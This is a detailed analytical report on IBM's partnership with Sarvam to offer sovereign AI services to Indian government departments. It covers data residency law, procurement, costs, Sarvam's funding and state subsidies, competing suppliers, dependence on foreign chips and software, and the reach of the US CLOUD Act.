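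A department should also check which Yotta service MeitY has approved. In the main text of the May release, IBM describes Shakti Cloud as MeitY-empanelled. In the company profile at the end, Yotta describes another of its clouds, Yntraa, as approved and lists Shakti Cloud separately without mentioning approval. Shakti Cloud may have its own approval or share Yntraa's, and the certificate would show which services are covered.

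Yotta has experience with public language services. It reports that the government's Bhashini platform now runs entirely on Indian cloud and GPU infrastructure. At the Maha Kumbh, a vast Hindu pilgrimage in Uttar Pradesh in early 2025, Bhashini provided translation and voice assistance in more than 11 Indian languages from Yotta's Shakti Cloud. This account comes from the supplier, and the service used neither IBM's platform nor Sarvam's, but the experience makes Yotta a plausible host for a busy helpline.

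### Which rules keep data in India

IBM and Sarvam both promise to meet India's data requirements. Some Indian rules require particular kinds of data to stay in the country, but no single rule requires this for all data. Other rules mainly concern security or responsibility.

| Rule | Applies to | Must the data stay in India? |
|---|---|---|
| Digital Personal Data Protection Act 2023 and Rules 2025 | Almost anyone who handles personal data digitally | Not in general, but the central government can impose limits |
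| MeitY's cloud approval | Cloud companies serving government | Yes |
| Aadhaar authentication regulations | Bodies that check identities through Aadhaar | Yes, for the servers that prepare and send the requests |
| CERT-In directions, 2022 | Companies, data centres and government bodies | The text requires it for system logs, but official guidance is looser |
| Reserve Bank circular on payment data, 2018 | Banks and payment companies | Yes, for payment data |
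| Reserve Bank directions on IT outsourcing, 2023 | Banks and other financial companies | No new general requirement |

The Data Protection Act lets an organisation send personal data abroad unless the central government restricts transfers to the country concerned. The government can also order large organisations that it designates as "significant" to keep specified kinds of personal data in India. A state pension department's cloud contract or use of Aadhaar is therefore more likely than the Act to require it to keep data in India.

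The Indian Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT-In), the national cybersecurity agency, issued directions in April 2022 that require organisations to keep their computer system logs for 180 days within Indian jurisdiction. In guidance published soon afterwards, CERT-In accepted storage abroad if the organisation could produce the logs on request. Sovereign Core would meet the stricter reading if its servers were in India.

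The same directions require organisations to report security incidents, including attacks on AI systems, within six hours of noticing them. Organisations must also set their clocks by official Indian time servers, or by servers that trace their time to those. A department that cuts Sovereign Core off from outside networks would therefore need its own accurate time server, a small requirement that would be easy to overlook in a demonstration.

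Banks face the strictest rule on where data is stored. In 2018 the Reserve Bank of India, the central bank, told payment operators to store all payment data only in India, with an exception for the foreign part of an international transaction. This data includes customers' details as well as amounts. If a customer phoned a bank's AI agent about a failed transfer, the recording and transcript could contain both, so the bank would be wise to store them in India.

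The Reserve Bank of India's 2023 directions on outsourcing make banks responsible for what their suppliers do and require contracts that let the bank and the regulator audit the supplier. Banks also need a plan for ending the arrangement and must report cyber incidents within six hours of the supplier detecting them. The directions don't add a location rule for all data. IBM and Sarvam would need to agree to audits and fast reporting before a bank could use their systems for important work.

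### What the data protection law requires of a department

The central government published the Data Protection Rules in mid-November 2025. The provisions that set up the Data Protection Board, which investigates violations, took effect at once. The provisions on consent managers, companies that help people give and withdraw permission, followed a year later. Most duties, including those on security, breach notices and individuals' rights, were to start in mid-May 2027. A pilot that began in early 2027 could therefore still be running when these duties took effect. The department should design the pilot to meet the full rules from the start, and check whether the government has amended the dates.

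Companies usually need a person's consent to process personal data. A government body can often use that data to provide a benefit, certificate or licence without seeking new consent, if the person consented earlier or the data comes from an official database that the central government has designated. The department must still follow the standards in the Rules, such as using only the data it needs, protecting it and naming someone who can answer questions. This exception covers a pension office checking its own records, but it doesn't obviously cover giving Sarvam recordings of callers to train a new model.

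The Act also lets the central government exempt particular bodies completely for reasons such as national security and public order. No government body has to erase personal data it no longer needs, even if the person asks. People can still demand corrections to data that the state uses to make decisions about them.

The exemption from erasure matters for a phone service because recordings accumulate. At the standard quality for phone lines, a four-minute call takes up about 2 megabytes. A helpline with 100,000 calls a day would collect about 70 terabytes in a year, which is cheap to store. The Rules generally require organisations to keep personal data and processing logs for at least a year, but the Act sets no firm upper limit for government departments. The state should set one so that there are fewer recordings to steal.

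### How a department would buy the service

A successful pilot doesn't usually entitle its suppliers to the contract. Central ministries must follow the General Financial Rules, which normally require competition and allow single-supplier purchases only in limited cases, such as when only one company makes the item. States have their own rules. Only Sarvam can sell Saaras, its speech recognition model, but several companies sell speech recognition for Hindi, so a department that asked for Saaras by name would have to justify that choice.

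The pilot may give IBM and Sarvam an advantage in a later tender, because their staff will know the department's systems and officials may base the requirements on what they have already seen. The department can reduce this advantage by keeping control of the test calls, the correct answers and the results. It could then test every bidder on the same calls, using machines it controls.

A preference for local products also affects central government purchases. A 2017 order, since revised, classifies suppliers by the share of the price that is value added in India. Those with at least 50% get the strongest preference, and those below 20% can normally bid only in international tenders. Suppose a joint bid costs ₹10 crore (₹100 million), and IBM's licences are the only part that counts as imported. If the licences cost ₹4 crore, the bid is 60% local and gets the strongest preference, but at ₹6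 crore it is only 40% local and doesn't. How IBM and Sarvam divide the price could therefore affect whether they win.

Price can also outweigh accuracy. Under finance ministry instructions from 2021, central bodies that score bids for services on both quality and price can generally give quality a weight of no more than 30%. If one system scores 90 for quality and costs ₹10 crore, and another scores 70 and costs ₹8 crore, the usual formula gives the better system 83 points and the cheaper one 91. A department that cares about misheard names should set a minimum accuracy for each language, so that a bidder can't make up for failing the test with a low price.

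### Who runs it, and who answers for errors

During a pilot, engineers from IBM and Sarvam can fix problems as they appear, but a permanent service needs its own operators. Staffing one post around the clock takes 168 hours of work a week, or about five people once leave and sickness are included. With one specialist on duty for the platform and another for the models, the state would need about ten people. It could hire them, use its IT agency or pay a contractor, who would then hold the administrator accounts.

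Those accounts would attract attackers. Phishing, in which a criminal pretends to be someone trustworthy, was the most common way into Indian organisations, according to the August data-breach report listed among IBM's announcements. That category includes phishing by phone and text message. Operators can expect a call from a convincing caller who claims to be from IBM support and asks for a password reset.

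If a supplier has a breach, the department is still legally responsible. Under the Data Protection Act, the organisation that decides why and how to use the data answers for its contractors' processing, whatever the contract says. Once the main duties are in force, the Board can impose a penalty of up to ₹250 crore (₹2.5 billion) for inadequate security. Penalties go to the central government's main account rather than to the people whose data leaked. A fine would therefore cost a state money, but a fine on a central ministry would mostly move money within the same government.

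Many errors wouldn't breach a supplier's contract. Suppose a caller says "Sumita", Saaras transcribes it as "Sunita", and the department's software opens the wrong record. Sarvam 105B then correctly reports that the pension in that record has been paid. Sovereign Core has run without a fault, and the speech model may be within the error rate that Sarvam promised. The pensioner gets the wrong answer, but each supplier can show that its own part met the contract.

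The department could avoid this dispute by hiring one lead contractor and counting a call as successful only if the system identified the right person, gave the right answer and registered the complaint correctly. The contract could require the contractor to investigate failures, correct affected records and pay for calls that officials have to repeat. A named official should have the power to reverse a decision and switch the service off. Sarvam replaces its models so often that the contract also needs a rule for updates, such as repeating the original accuracy tests before a new version takes live calls.

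### Bharat Core and the record since July

IBM's most relevant announcement in India after July was probably Bharat Core, which it presented in Mumbai on October 13. IBM's India head, Sandip Patel, described it in an interview in Business Standard's *Vigilance, not pause, answer to AI risks* (2026) as a set of "20 to 25 different tools and connectors" that sits on top of Sovereign Core and links it to Indian systems such as Aadhaar. A connector is software that lets two systems exchange requests and data. Patel said Bharat Core was helping to make "digital swaraj", or digital self-rule, real.

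Patel's description doesn't include any language or speech models, and there is no sign that Sarvam is part of the product. A phone service that runs Sarvam's models on Sovereign Core might still use Bharat Core's Aadhaar connector to check a caller's identity, which would save some programming. The department would also need permission from UIDAI and a separate connection to its own pension database. The connectors don't solve the problem of finding Indian rules in Sovereign Core's compliance library.

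It isn't clear whether customers can get Bharat Core yet. The summaries in IBM's list of Indian press releases don't mention it, and neither does its page for the *Think on Tour Mumbai 2026* event. A buyer should ask for the list of connectors and find out which already work.

On the same day, IBM signed a memorandum with MeitY Startup Hub, the ministry's programme for young technology companies. According to IBM, the memorandum offers start-ups technology, mentoring and help to grow. Hindustan Times reported it together with Bharat Core, but the two are separate. The memorandum isn't an order for Sovereign Core or an official approval of it, and it doesn't make the ministry a customer of the Sarvam partnership.

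The Mumbai event would have been a good opportunity to show progress. The speakers included Alok Kumar, the senior official in Uttar Pradesh's IT department, which had signed the Lucknow agreement. They also included a Yotta executive and Sriram Raghavan, who had represented IBM at the July announcement. IBM lists no speakers from Sarvam.

Patel's example of sovereign AI that IBM had already built was the Andhra Pradesh project with BharatGen, a competitor of Sarvam. IBM (2026) announced this "Swadeshi [home-grown] AI stack" in February for services in Telugu and other regional languages. By October IBM was preparing a white paper on the design, according to Business Standard. The project appears to be further along than anything IBM has announced with Sarvam, though a working design doesn't mean that citizens are using the service.

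In November IBM announced a collaboration with the insurer Axis Max Life, the kind of regulated company that the Sarvam partnership is meant to serve, but IBM's summary doesn't mention Sarvam. Four days later IBM published the Indian results of its sovereignty survey, in which 88% of respondents were highly confident that they could demonstrate sovereign control, while 35% had evidence that met IBM's highest standard.

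As of early December 2026, IBM and Sarvam have not publicly named a joint pilot, a tender they have entered together or a live service that uses both companies' products.

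## The money, computing power and other deals behind the partnership

Neither IBM nor Sarvam has explained why it chose the other. They announced no payment between them and no IBM investment in Sarvam, so their motives must be inferred from what each company has and lacks.

### What each company brings

IBM brings customers to the partnership. On its partnership page, Sarvam credits IBM with "decades of delivery across central and state government programmes" as well as a platform. A department that already has IBM contracts and staff who know Red Hat's software may find it easier to add a Sarvam model to those contracts than to sign up a three-year-old start-up. Sarvam's head of sales and business development appears in the photograph that IBM issued with the announcement, which is weak evidence that Sarvam sees IBM as a sales channel.

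Sarvam brings Indian models to the partnership, and IBM can't sell its own Granite language models as Indian. In November, IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, said that India was trying to encourage home-made AI and would use it for government purposes, according to IANS's *India ready to play a bigger role on global AI stage* (2026). If Krishna is right, IBM needs Indian models to offer the government. Sarvam's share of a joint bid could also help the bid qualify for the purchasing preference for local suppliers.

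In the same interview, Krishna called it dangerous for a government to write industrial policy from the top down, because that amounts to asking it to pick winners. India has already picked winners to some extent by subsidising Sarvam's computing, and IBM now stands to benefit from the public standing that Sarvam gained.

### Sarvam's funding and owners

Sarvam, whose legal name is Axonwise Private Limited, raised $41 million in December 2023, according to Entrepreneur India's *AI Firm Sarvam Turns Unicorn After USD 234M Series B Funding*. In June 2026 it raised $234 million of a targeted $300 million, at a valuation of $1.5 billion (Sarvam's *Announcing Series B* (2026)). An extension of about $75 million in August brought its total funding since its founding to nearly $349 million, according to Kanchwala's *Sarvam AI Onboards Nvidia As Strategic Investor*.

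| Investor | Country | What is known |
|---|---|---|
| Founders | India | Over 38% between them |
| HCLTech | India | $150 million in June; 9.95% after the August extension |
| Nvidia | United States | About $25 million in August for 1.66% |
| Glade Brook Capital | United States | About $20 million in August for 1.33% |
| Bessemer Venture Partners | United States | Joined in June |
| Khosla Ventures | United States | Earlier investor that invested again in June |
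| Peak XV Partners | India and Singapore | Earlier investor that invested again in June |
| Lightspeed | United States | Led the 2023 round |
| Gaja Capital | India | Joined in August |

Kanchwala calls the founders' 38% stake a majority, but it is less than half. The founders could still control the company if their shares carried extra votes or if the other shareholders were divided.

HCLTech paid ₹1,427.25 crore for 41,421 shares, according to its stock exchange filing, *Disclosure under Regulation 30* (2026). That is about ₹344,570 a share, the same price the August investors paid. Nvidia's investment therefore brought Sarvam more money and a famous shareholder but didn't raise the value of existing shares.

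HCLTech's stake in Sarvam complicates the IBM partnership. HCLTech sells IT services to large organisations, as IBM's consulting business does. It told the stock exchange that it wanted to speed up the adoption of sovereign AI by governments and regulated industries, the same customers IBM and Sarvam are pursuing. A state that wanted Sarvam's models could receive proposals from both IBM and HCLTech, which could help it negotiate.

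Sarvam accounted for $346 million of the $399 million that Indian-language AI start-ups raised in 2026, according to figures from the data company Tracxn in Business Standard's *Sarvam dominates Indic AI funding in 2026 with 87% share* (2026). The rounds Sarvam announced this year total only about $309 million, so Tracxn may have included some earlier money. These sums are small by international standards. Krishnadevan (2026), in *India's Sovereign AI Push Gets a Tailwind from Sarvam's Round*, called the June round "a drop in the ocean" beside the spending of the leading AI companies.

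### Revenue and losses

Sarvam's revenue is still small. According to HCLTech, it was nil in the year to March 2024, ₹1.5 crore the following year and an unaudited ₹45.1 crore (about $4.8 million) in the year to March 2026. Revenue grew thirtyfold in the last year, but investors valued the company at more than 300 times its annual sales.

The filing doesn't include a profit or loss, but Sarvam very probably lost money. By Kumar's estimate, the computing for three models cost about $20 million, roughly four times the latest year's revenue, and the company also had to pay its staff. Public subsidies would have covered part of the computing bill.

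Krutrim, another Indian AI company, paused its chip design work, concentrated on renting out AI computing, and reported its first annual profit on revenue of about ₹300 crore in the same financial year, according to Daily Excelsior's *Krutrim announces strategic pivot to AI cloud services*. That is nearly seven times Sarvam's revenue. Krutrim's results make it easier to understand why Sarvam also began hosting other developers' models, though one company's results don't prove that hosting is more profitable than training models.

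Sarvam is now putting more effort into sales. It appointed Sashikumar Sreedharan, the former head of Google Cloud in India, as president and chief business officer. Business Today's *Sarvam's next big bet* (2026) describes building a sustainable business as the company's bigger test, and IBM's government accounts would help Sarvam do that.

Sarvam raised over 60 times its annual revenue in 2026, so in the near term it is probably more likely to change direction than to run out of money. If it lost interest in government work, a department could keep running 105B because the weights are public. The department could lose the speech models, though, unless its contract let it keep using the installed copies or required Sarvam to deposit the files with a third party who would release them if support ended.

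### Chips from the IndiaAI Mission

In April 2025 the Indian government selected Sarvam to develop an open-source language model with 120 billion parameters. The IndiaAI Mission, the government programme that funds AI computing and models, gave the company access to 4,096 Nvidia H100 chips for six months, according to TICE News' *IndiaAI Mission Powers Sarvam's Open Source Leap in AI*. Yotta supplied the chips. The subsidy covered ₹98.68 crore, or 40%, of the total cost of ₹246.71 crore.

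If the chips ran nonstop for six months, Sarvam received about 17.9 million GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one chip running for one hour). On that assumption, the full cost was about ₹138 per GPU-hour, or about ₹83 after the subsidy.

The award was exceptionally large. By August 2026 the mission had approved 9.3 million subsidised GPU-hours for 237 projects, according to ANI's *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026). Sarvam's allocation alone would be almost twice that, so the total probably excludes the chips for foundation models, which are large general-purpose models that developers adapt to many uses. By then the government had chosen 20 proposals for such models, including Sarvam's.

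Sources disagree about how much of the bill the state paid:

| Source | Public support |
|---|---|
| TICE News, from IndiaAI data | ₹98.68 crore, or 40% of Sarvam's cost |
| Press Information Bureau, profile of Sarvam | ₹246.72 crore of "financial and compute support" |
| Press Information Bureau, note on AI models | Up to 25% of start-ups' computing costs, through grants and equity |
| Outlook Business' *Govt Offers 100% Subsidy under IndiaAI Mission to Start-ups* | 100% for foundation models and 40% for other work |

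In June, Free Press Journal cited an Economic Times report that the government would probably own 1–2% of Sarvam. In return for the chips, Sarvam had issued the government compulsorily convertible debentures, a form of debt that must later convert into shares.

At the price HCLTech paid, ₹246.71 crore would buy about 1.8% of the company. The ₹148 crore left after the subsidy would buy 1.1%, and the ₹98.68 crore subsidy 0.7%. The reported range fits best if the state paid the whole bill and took shares for some or all of it. This is only an inference, because such debentures often convert at a discount, which would make the stake larger. Writing in August, Kanchwala doesn't mention a government stake, so the conversion may not have happened by then.

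The IndiaAI Mission's call for proposals tied payments to milestones and allowed the mission to take equity in developers later by mutual agreement, according to Outlook Business' *Govt May Take Equity Stake In AI model Makers*. Abhishek Singh, a senior MeitY official, said that developers could make money from their models but that the government would "retain full autonomy" to use them for public good (Outlook Business' *Govt Will Have Full Autonomy To Use Models Backed By IndiaAI Mission*). Sarvam also said it would release the models under open-source licences, and it has done so with its 30B and 105B models.

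Singh's condition could save a department money on speech models such as Saaras and Bulbul, which Sarvam sells under commercial licences. The Press Information Bureau describes the supported work as "large language and speech models". If public money helped to build either model, a department might already have a right to use it, so it should ask MeitY which models the agreement covers before paying for a licence. The condition makes little difference for 105B, which anyone may use without paying.

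The published conditions don't stop Sarvam from selling access to foreign models, a practice its critics objected to in November. In *India Wants AI Champions, Where is Its AI Industry?*, Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan accept that a company with public support should answer for the technology it was supposed to develop. But they put more of the blame on policy, arguing that India has backed a few companies without building the wider industry those companies need. Sarvam did deliver a large open model, so the complaint is about what it does next.

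### Sarvam's own deals with government

Sarvam has several routes into government that don't involve IBM. Some are agreements to do particular work, while others mainly record plans.

| Partner | Form | Work | Published value |
|---|---|---|---|
| UIDAI | One-year agreement from March 2025, with an optional second year | Voice agents for Aadhaar holders | None |
| Maharashtra | State resolution approving a purchase | AI workspace for about 2,500 users | ₹11.26 crore over two years |
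| Odisha | Memorandum, February 2026 | 50-megawatt AI data centre; tools for mining and job training | None |
| Tamil Nadu and IIT Madras | Partnership that Sarvam announced with Odisha's | Research park with a 20-megawatt data centre; citizen helpline | None |
| Headquarters Integrated Defence Staff | Five-year memorandum, October 2026 | AI applications for the three armed services | None |
| IBM | Collaboration announced in July 2026 | Demonstrations and pilots | None |

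Maharashtra's purchase is the only one with a public price, about ₹22,500 per user per year, or roughly $20 a month. This modest state order, worth ₹5.6 crore a year, would have added about an eighth to Sarvam's latest annual revenue.

Sarvam has also worked for the Ministry of Agriculture. Sarvam says its voice agents collected data from 17 million farmers, but it doesn't say what the ministry paid or how many of the answers were accurate. Even so, this is completed, large-scale work, so it is better evidence of what Sarvam can do for a ministry than any of the memoranda.

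The two data centres planned for Odisha and Tamil Nadu are far more ambitious, with a combined capacity of 70 megawatts. If every eight H100 chips use 10 kilowatts, and cooling and other equipment use a fifth of the total power, the centres could run about 45,000 chips, 11 times as many as Sarvam received from the IndiaAI Mission. At an assumed $25,000 each, the chips alone would cost about $1.1 billion, three times all the money Sarvam has raised. Someone else would have to pay for most of this, but Sarvam gives no investment figure for either project and names no financier.

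Sarvam says it is "planning to develop" the Odisha facility, which would serve the state and sell capacity to other states. The Press Information Bureau describes the partners as "establishing" it, which makes the project sound further along.

Tamil Nadu's plans overlap most with the IBM partnership. The state plans a single AI helpline for welfare and public services, and its industries minister spoke of people in rural and tribal areas using voice to get help with benefits and grievances. IBM and Sarvam describe almost the same service. If Sarvam builds the Tamil Nadu version with the state and IIT Madras, it will have shown that it can provide such a service without IBM's platform, at least where it controls the data centre.

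The defence agreement is also a memorandum rather than a contract, and it has a five-year term. The work will consist of several separate projects, according to IANS's *Defence Ministry arm, Sarvam sign pact for tri-service AI projects* (2026). The ministry is interested in finding targets and combining data from different sensors, among other things, with people overseeing operational decisions. Chanakya, a division Sarvam keeps separate from its other business, will do the work using models such as 105B. Each project will presumably need its own approval and budget before it brings Sarvam any revenue.

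### IBM's other Indian partners

IBM isn't relying on Sarvam either. The table compares the Sarvam partnership with IBM's September 2025 agreement with BharatGen, a government-funded consortium led by IIT Bombay, and with the Andhra Pradesh project of February 2026.

| | BharatGen | Andhra Pradesh | Sarvam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named government customer | None | The state government | None |
| Models | BharatGen's, with IBM's Granite | BharatGen's, with further training in Telugu | Sarvam's |
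| Computing | Not specified | NxtGen's cloud and GPUs | The customer's own or rented machines |
| IBM products named | watsonx and Red Hat OpenShift AI | None | Sovereign Core |
| Work | Templates, data preparation, governance, tests, research | Advice on design and operation | Pilots, starter kits, advice, knowledge sharing |

IBM's agreement with BharatGen involves more model development than its partnership with Sarvam. IBM and BharatGen planned to prepare training data together, write new tests for Indian languages and study new model designs. IBM and Sarvam have announced no such joint work, and treat Sarvam's models as finished products to install on IBM's platform.

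The Andhra Pradesh project looks the most complete because it has a customer, a model developer and a cloud company with GPUs. But in February IBM (2026) described it as "plans to collaborate", and the only service that all three suppliers clearly committed to was advice on the system's design, architecture and operation. The state wanted the system to work either on an Indian cloud or in the state's own data centre.

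Having more than one model supplier makes sense for IBM because it earns money from the platform whichever model a customer picks, and a state that prefers a publicly funded consortium can choose BharatGen's model. IBM's sales staff may therefore offer the same official both Sarvam's model and a competitor's. A department should ask IBM to demonstrate both on the department's own recordings and letters, since IBM has less reason than either developer to favour one of them.

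### What a department could buy instead

A department that wants a multilingual phone service has several other options in late 2026. *Sarvam has India's AI edge, but can it survive Big Tech's shadow?* (Dhruvaraj, 2026) describes a market already crowded with global companies, where Sarvam tries to stand out through local languages and local deployment.

| Option | Published price | Where it runs | Indian languages | Who operates it |
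|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM and Sarvam | None | Department's data centre or an approved cloud | Recognises speech in 22, speaks 10 | Department or its contractor |
| Sarvam's hosted service | ₹25 per million output tokens for 105B | Servers that Sarvam runs in India | Same | Sarvam |
| BharatGen on NxtGen's cloud | None in the Andhra Pradesh plan | NxtGen's cloud in India | BharatGen is aiming for 22 or more | NxtGen and the department |
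| Isolated system from a US cloud company | Usually by quotation | Customer's building or a partner's | Depends on the model | Customer, partner or the cloud company |
| Downloaded model on rented GPUs | Model free; GPUs ₹65 an hour on average under IndiaAI | Approved Indian provider | Depends on the model | Department or its contractor |

American cloud companies sell products for customers who don't want an ordinary public cloud. Google has an air-gapped version of its cloud that can run Gemini models on machines in the customer's building. Microsoft has a "sovereign private cloud" that can also work without a connection to Microsoft's data centres. These products compete directly with Sovereign Core, and Google's comes with a stronger general model than 105B. But Gemini's weights are not public, so a department couldn't move the model to another supplier's platform if it had a dispute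 with Google.

Downloadable models give a department more freedom, and many good ones are available besides Sarvam's. AI4Bharat, a research group at IIT Madras, has released speech recognition for all 22 scheduled languages under an open licence. The government's Bhashini platform already handles speech for the central complaints portal. A capable technical team could combine these with an open language model and pay no licence fees, but it would have to do the testing, integration and repairs that IBM and Sarvam would otherwise charge for.

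The IndiaAI Mission offers fairly cheap computing. Minister Ashwini Vaishnaw told Parliament that the programme had 34,381 GPUs at an average subsidised price of ₹65 an hour, according to siliconindia's *IndiaAI Mission Powers Ahead with Subsidised GPUs, Indigenous Models & Skill Push*. Government bodies, start-ups and researchers can all apply. The department would need to check whether the subsidy covers a permanent service as well as development work.

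Sarvam's prices for hosted use have fallen quickly. In July it charged $0.80 per million tokens for 105B, compared with $4.50 for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Mini and $9 for one of Google's Gemini 3.5 models, according to an AskFuzz summary that cites NDTV Profit. Sarvam chose the models for that comparison. Its later price of ₹25 (about $0.26) is less than a third of the July price.

Suppose a helpline takes 100,000 calls a day and each uses 10,000 tokens, because the application sends the model the conversation so far and the relevant rules before every reply. That comes to a billion tokens a day. The language model would cost:

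| Way of running the model | Cost per day |
|---|---|
| Sarvam's hosted 105B, at ₹25 per million tokens | ₹25,000 |
| Sarvam's hosted 105B, at the July price | ₹76,000 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini, at the price Sarvam quoted | ₹4.3 lakh (₹430,000) |
| Eight rented H100s, at ₹138 an hour each | ₹26,500 |

The ₹25,000 figure depends on Sarvam charging no more for input tokens than for output tokens, and the last row depends on eight chips being able to keep up with the busiest hour. If both assumptions are roughly right, renting its own chips would cost a department about as much as using Sarvam's hosted service, before paying staff to run them. The department would be paying IBM and its own operators mainly for control over the system, since it wouldn't save anything on computing.

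Even the most expensive option in the table costs only about ₹4 a call. Speech recognition, speech synthesis, phone lines and staff would cost extra, and a department could easily spend more on officials who take over failed calls than on the language model. A model that costs five times as much could therefore be worth buying for Hindi or Tamil if it prevented enough failed calls.

Departments could compare IBM and Sarvam with the alternatives more easily if the companies quoted separate prices for the platform, the speech models, installation and support. A department could then keep Saaras and replace Sovereign Core, or the reverse. If it were given only a single price for the "combined offering", it couldn't tell which half it was paying too much for.

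## How much control India gains

India would not control every layer of the system on which IBM and Sarvam promise to run government services, although IBM calls it "full stack sovereign AI". The full stack includes everything from the chips up to the applications, but no Indian company makes suitable chips, and IBM and Red Hat write most of the platform. A department could still gain a good deal of control over a system it has already installed, but much less over its ability to update or expand that system.

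### The dispute over foreign suppliers

Kiran Gajendra, a network and security architect, argues against such claims in *India has built a sovereign AI model. Almost everything underneath is rented* (ThePrint, 2026). He accepts that Sarvam's models are sovereign, but Sarvam trained them on Nvidia chips. Those chips contain memory from three companies, none of them Indian, and depend on American design software and Dutch machinery. Gajendra argues that a country's least replaceable supplier limits its independence.

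Neil Shah of the research firm Counterpoint told Business Today (2026) that India can't build its sovereignty solely on rented intellectual property. The Takshashila Institution's *Pathways to AI Sovereignty for India* calls dealing with the security risks of foreign technology "non-negotiable", and lists the dominance of a few companies in models, cloud services and computing among its concerns. Writing about Mythos, an Anthropic model that finds software flaws, the Mumbai think tank Gateway House warns of infrastructure that is "only as secure as a foreign corporation's goodwill". None of these critics was discussing IBM's deal with Sarvam, but their worry also applies to a department that relies on IBM for security updates.

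In July 2025, Microsoft cut off Nayara Energy, India's second-largest private oil refiner, from its cloud services and email, according to Business Today (2026). Microsoft was responding to European Union sanctions. Gajendra, who describes the case without naming the companies, writes that the customer's daily operations stopped until a court intervened.

IBM responds to this kind of criticism by saying that control depends on who operates the system. The Nayara case partly supports IBM, because Microsoft could cut off the service only because it ran it. If a department ran Sovereign Core on its own machines, IBM would have no service to switch off. IBM also says it designed the product for "replaceability", so that customers can still choose other options. NxtGen, the Indian cloud company that praised OpenShift in a Red Hat announcement, takes a similar view, but it is an IBM partner.

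*The New Rules of Digital Sovereignty* (2026), a report by the analyst firm Futurum, sets a stricter standard, under which a sovereign platform should keep working through sanctions or the vendor's withdrawal, and customers should be able to move to another platform without redesigning their applications. Futurum finds that Sovereign Core fits its principles, but bases this on the product's design and reports no trial without IBM's support. The report also includes a profile of IBM, and Futurum discloses that it works for companies it writes about.

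Hardly anyone proposes that India make everything itself. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) treats AI sovereignty as a matter of degree and recommends "managed interdependence" to countries such as India. Tech Policy Press says full autonomy is too expensive for most emerging economies. The paper *Sovereign AI (2025)* adds that policies meant to secure national control can damage the open-source collaboration and global supply chains that the best models depend on.

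IBM has the stronger argument about a system that is already running. If Nvidia refused to sell India any more chips, a system in a Lucknow data centre would keep answering calls with the chips it already had. The critics have the stronger argument about what happens later, when the department needs a security fix or more capacity. Gajendra himself separates running AI from building it, and thinks India can become independent much more easily in running it.

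### Testing the stack layer by layer

The table assumes that a department owns its machines and runs Sovereign Core with Sarvam's models. The times are rough estimates.

| Layer | Who could refuse or withdraw it | Who can inspect or change it | When the operator would feel it | Possible replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Nvidia or AMD, or the US government | Mostly the maker | When chips fail or demand grows, perhaps years | Few good ones outside the United States |
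| Servers | Manufacturer | Owner can change parts; maker controls some built-in software | When parts fail | Several manufacturers |
| Operating software | Red Hat, for updates and support | Anyone, where the code is open | At the next serious security flaw | Community versions of Linux and Kubernetes |
| Control plane | IBM, for new versions and possibly the right to use it | Department changes settings; IBM controls the closed code | At the next flaw or licence renewal | Another platform, after months of work |
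| Language model | Sarvam, for future versions only | Anyone can test or retrain 105B | When its answers become outdated | BharatGen's models or other open weights |
| Speech models | Sarvam, through the licence | Mainly Sarvam | When the licence ends | AI4Bharat's models or the Bhashini service |
| Data | Department, if it keeps its own copies | Department | At once, if it loses them | Backups |
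| Staff | Department or its contractor | Department can retrain or replace its own people | The same day | A second trained team |
| Law | Indian and American authorities | Legislatures and courts | From days to years | Suppliers with fewer ties to the United States |

Chips are the hardest layer to replace, but losing access to new ones would be among the slowest supply problems to disrupt a service. In a March article about Sarvam, Business Today (2026) quoted an estimate that India would have to import chips for perhaps another five years. A state could keep a service running for some time by buying spares. If a helpline needs 16 GPUs, the state buys 20, and 5% of the working cards fail each year, the helpline would on average fall below 16 after a little more than four years. The four spares wouldn't be enough to let it serve twice as many callers.

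The open parts of the operating software give a department more choice. OpenShift has a free community version called OKD, and anyone can run the inference program vLLM without a contract. If Red Hat stopped serving India, engineers could build fixes from the public code. They couldn't do this for any closed-source part of IBM's portal or compliance centre.

Sarvam also depends on American technology to make new models. It trained its main ones with Nvidia's Megatron-LM and NeMo software, according to Business Today. This dependence is limited because Nvidia publishes the code for both and can't take back copies Sarvam already has. But Sanchit Vir Gogia of Greyhound Research told Business Today that a team that builds deeply around Nvidia's tools will find switching slow, expensive and risky. He still considers mature foreign tools the normal way for a country to start.

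The fastest failures could come from within India, because a local contractor or data centre host can cut off a department's access faster than the US government can draft an export rule. If a contractor holds all the administrator passwords and leaves over an unpaid bill, the department loses control of its platform the same day. The Indian owner of a rented data centre can shut the department out just as quickly.

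### What the CLOUD Act reaches

Critics of American cloud companies often cite the Clarifying Lawful Overseas Use of Data Act, or CLOUD Act. The US Congress passed it in March 2018, while the Supreme Court was considering whether Microsoft had to give investigators emails stored on a server in Ireland. The Act added section 2713 to Title 18 of the US Code, requiring providers to disclose data within their "possession, custody, or control", whether it is inside or outside the United States. A provider that controlled recordings stored in Lucknow therefore could not refuse to disclose them on the grounds that they were in India.

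But the section covers only providers of an "electronic communication service", such as email, or a "remote computing service". The U.S. Department of Justice's *Promoting Public Safety, Privacy, and the Rule of Law Around the World* (2019) gives the legal definition of a remote computing service as storage or processing offered to the public over a communications network. IBM provides such a service when it rents out its cloud. It is much harder to argue that IBM provides one when a department installs IBM's software on its own servers.

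The Act doesn't define "possession, custody, or control". *Defining the Scope of “Possession, Custody, or Control” for Privacy Issues* (Hemmings, Srinivasan and Swire, 2020) examines how American courts have read the same words in other laws, and describes two kinds of control. A company has legal control if it has a right to the data, for example under a contract, and day-to-day control if it can access the data in practice. Complete control of either kind would probably be enough for a court to order disclosure. A company with neither is unlikely to receive such an order, and investigators would have to approach someone else.

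If a department runs Sovereign Core alone, holds its own encryption keys and gives IBM no right to the data, IBM has neither kind of control over the pension calls. A court couldn't get much from IBM, because IBM wouldn't have the recordings or be able to fetch them. IBM would still have its own records about the department, such as invoices and support requests.

Remote support and managed services change this:

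| Arrangement | Who has day-to-day control | What IBM or Red Hat might have to disclose |
|---|---|---|
| Department runs everything | Department | Its own business and support records |
| Department uploads logs to get help | Department, but the supplier holds the uploaded copies | The support ticket and uploaded files |
| Supplier's engineer logs in remotely | Shared during the session | Files the engineer copied, and possibly others within reach |
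| IBM operates the platform as a service | IBM | Potentially all the data its staff can reach |

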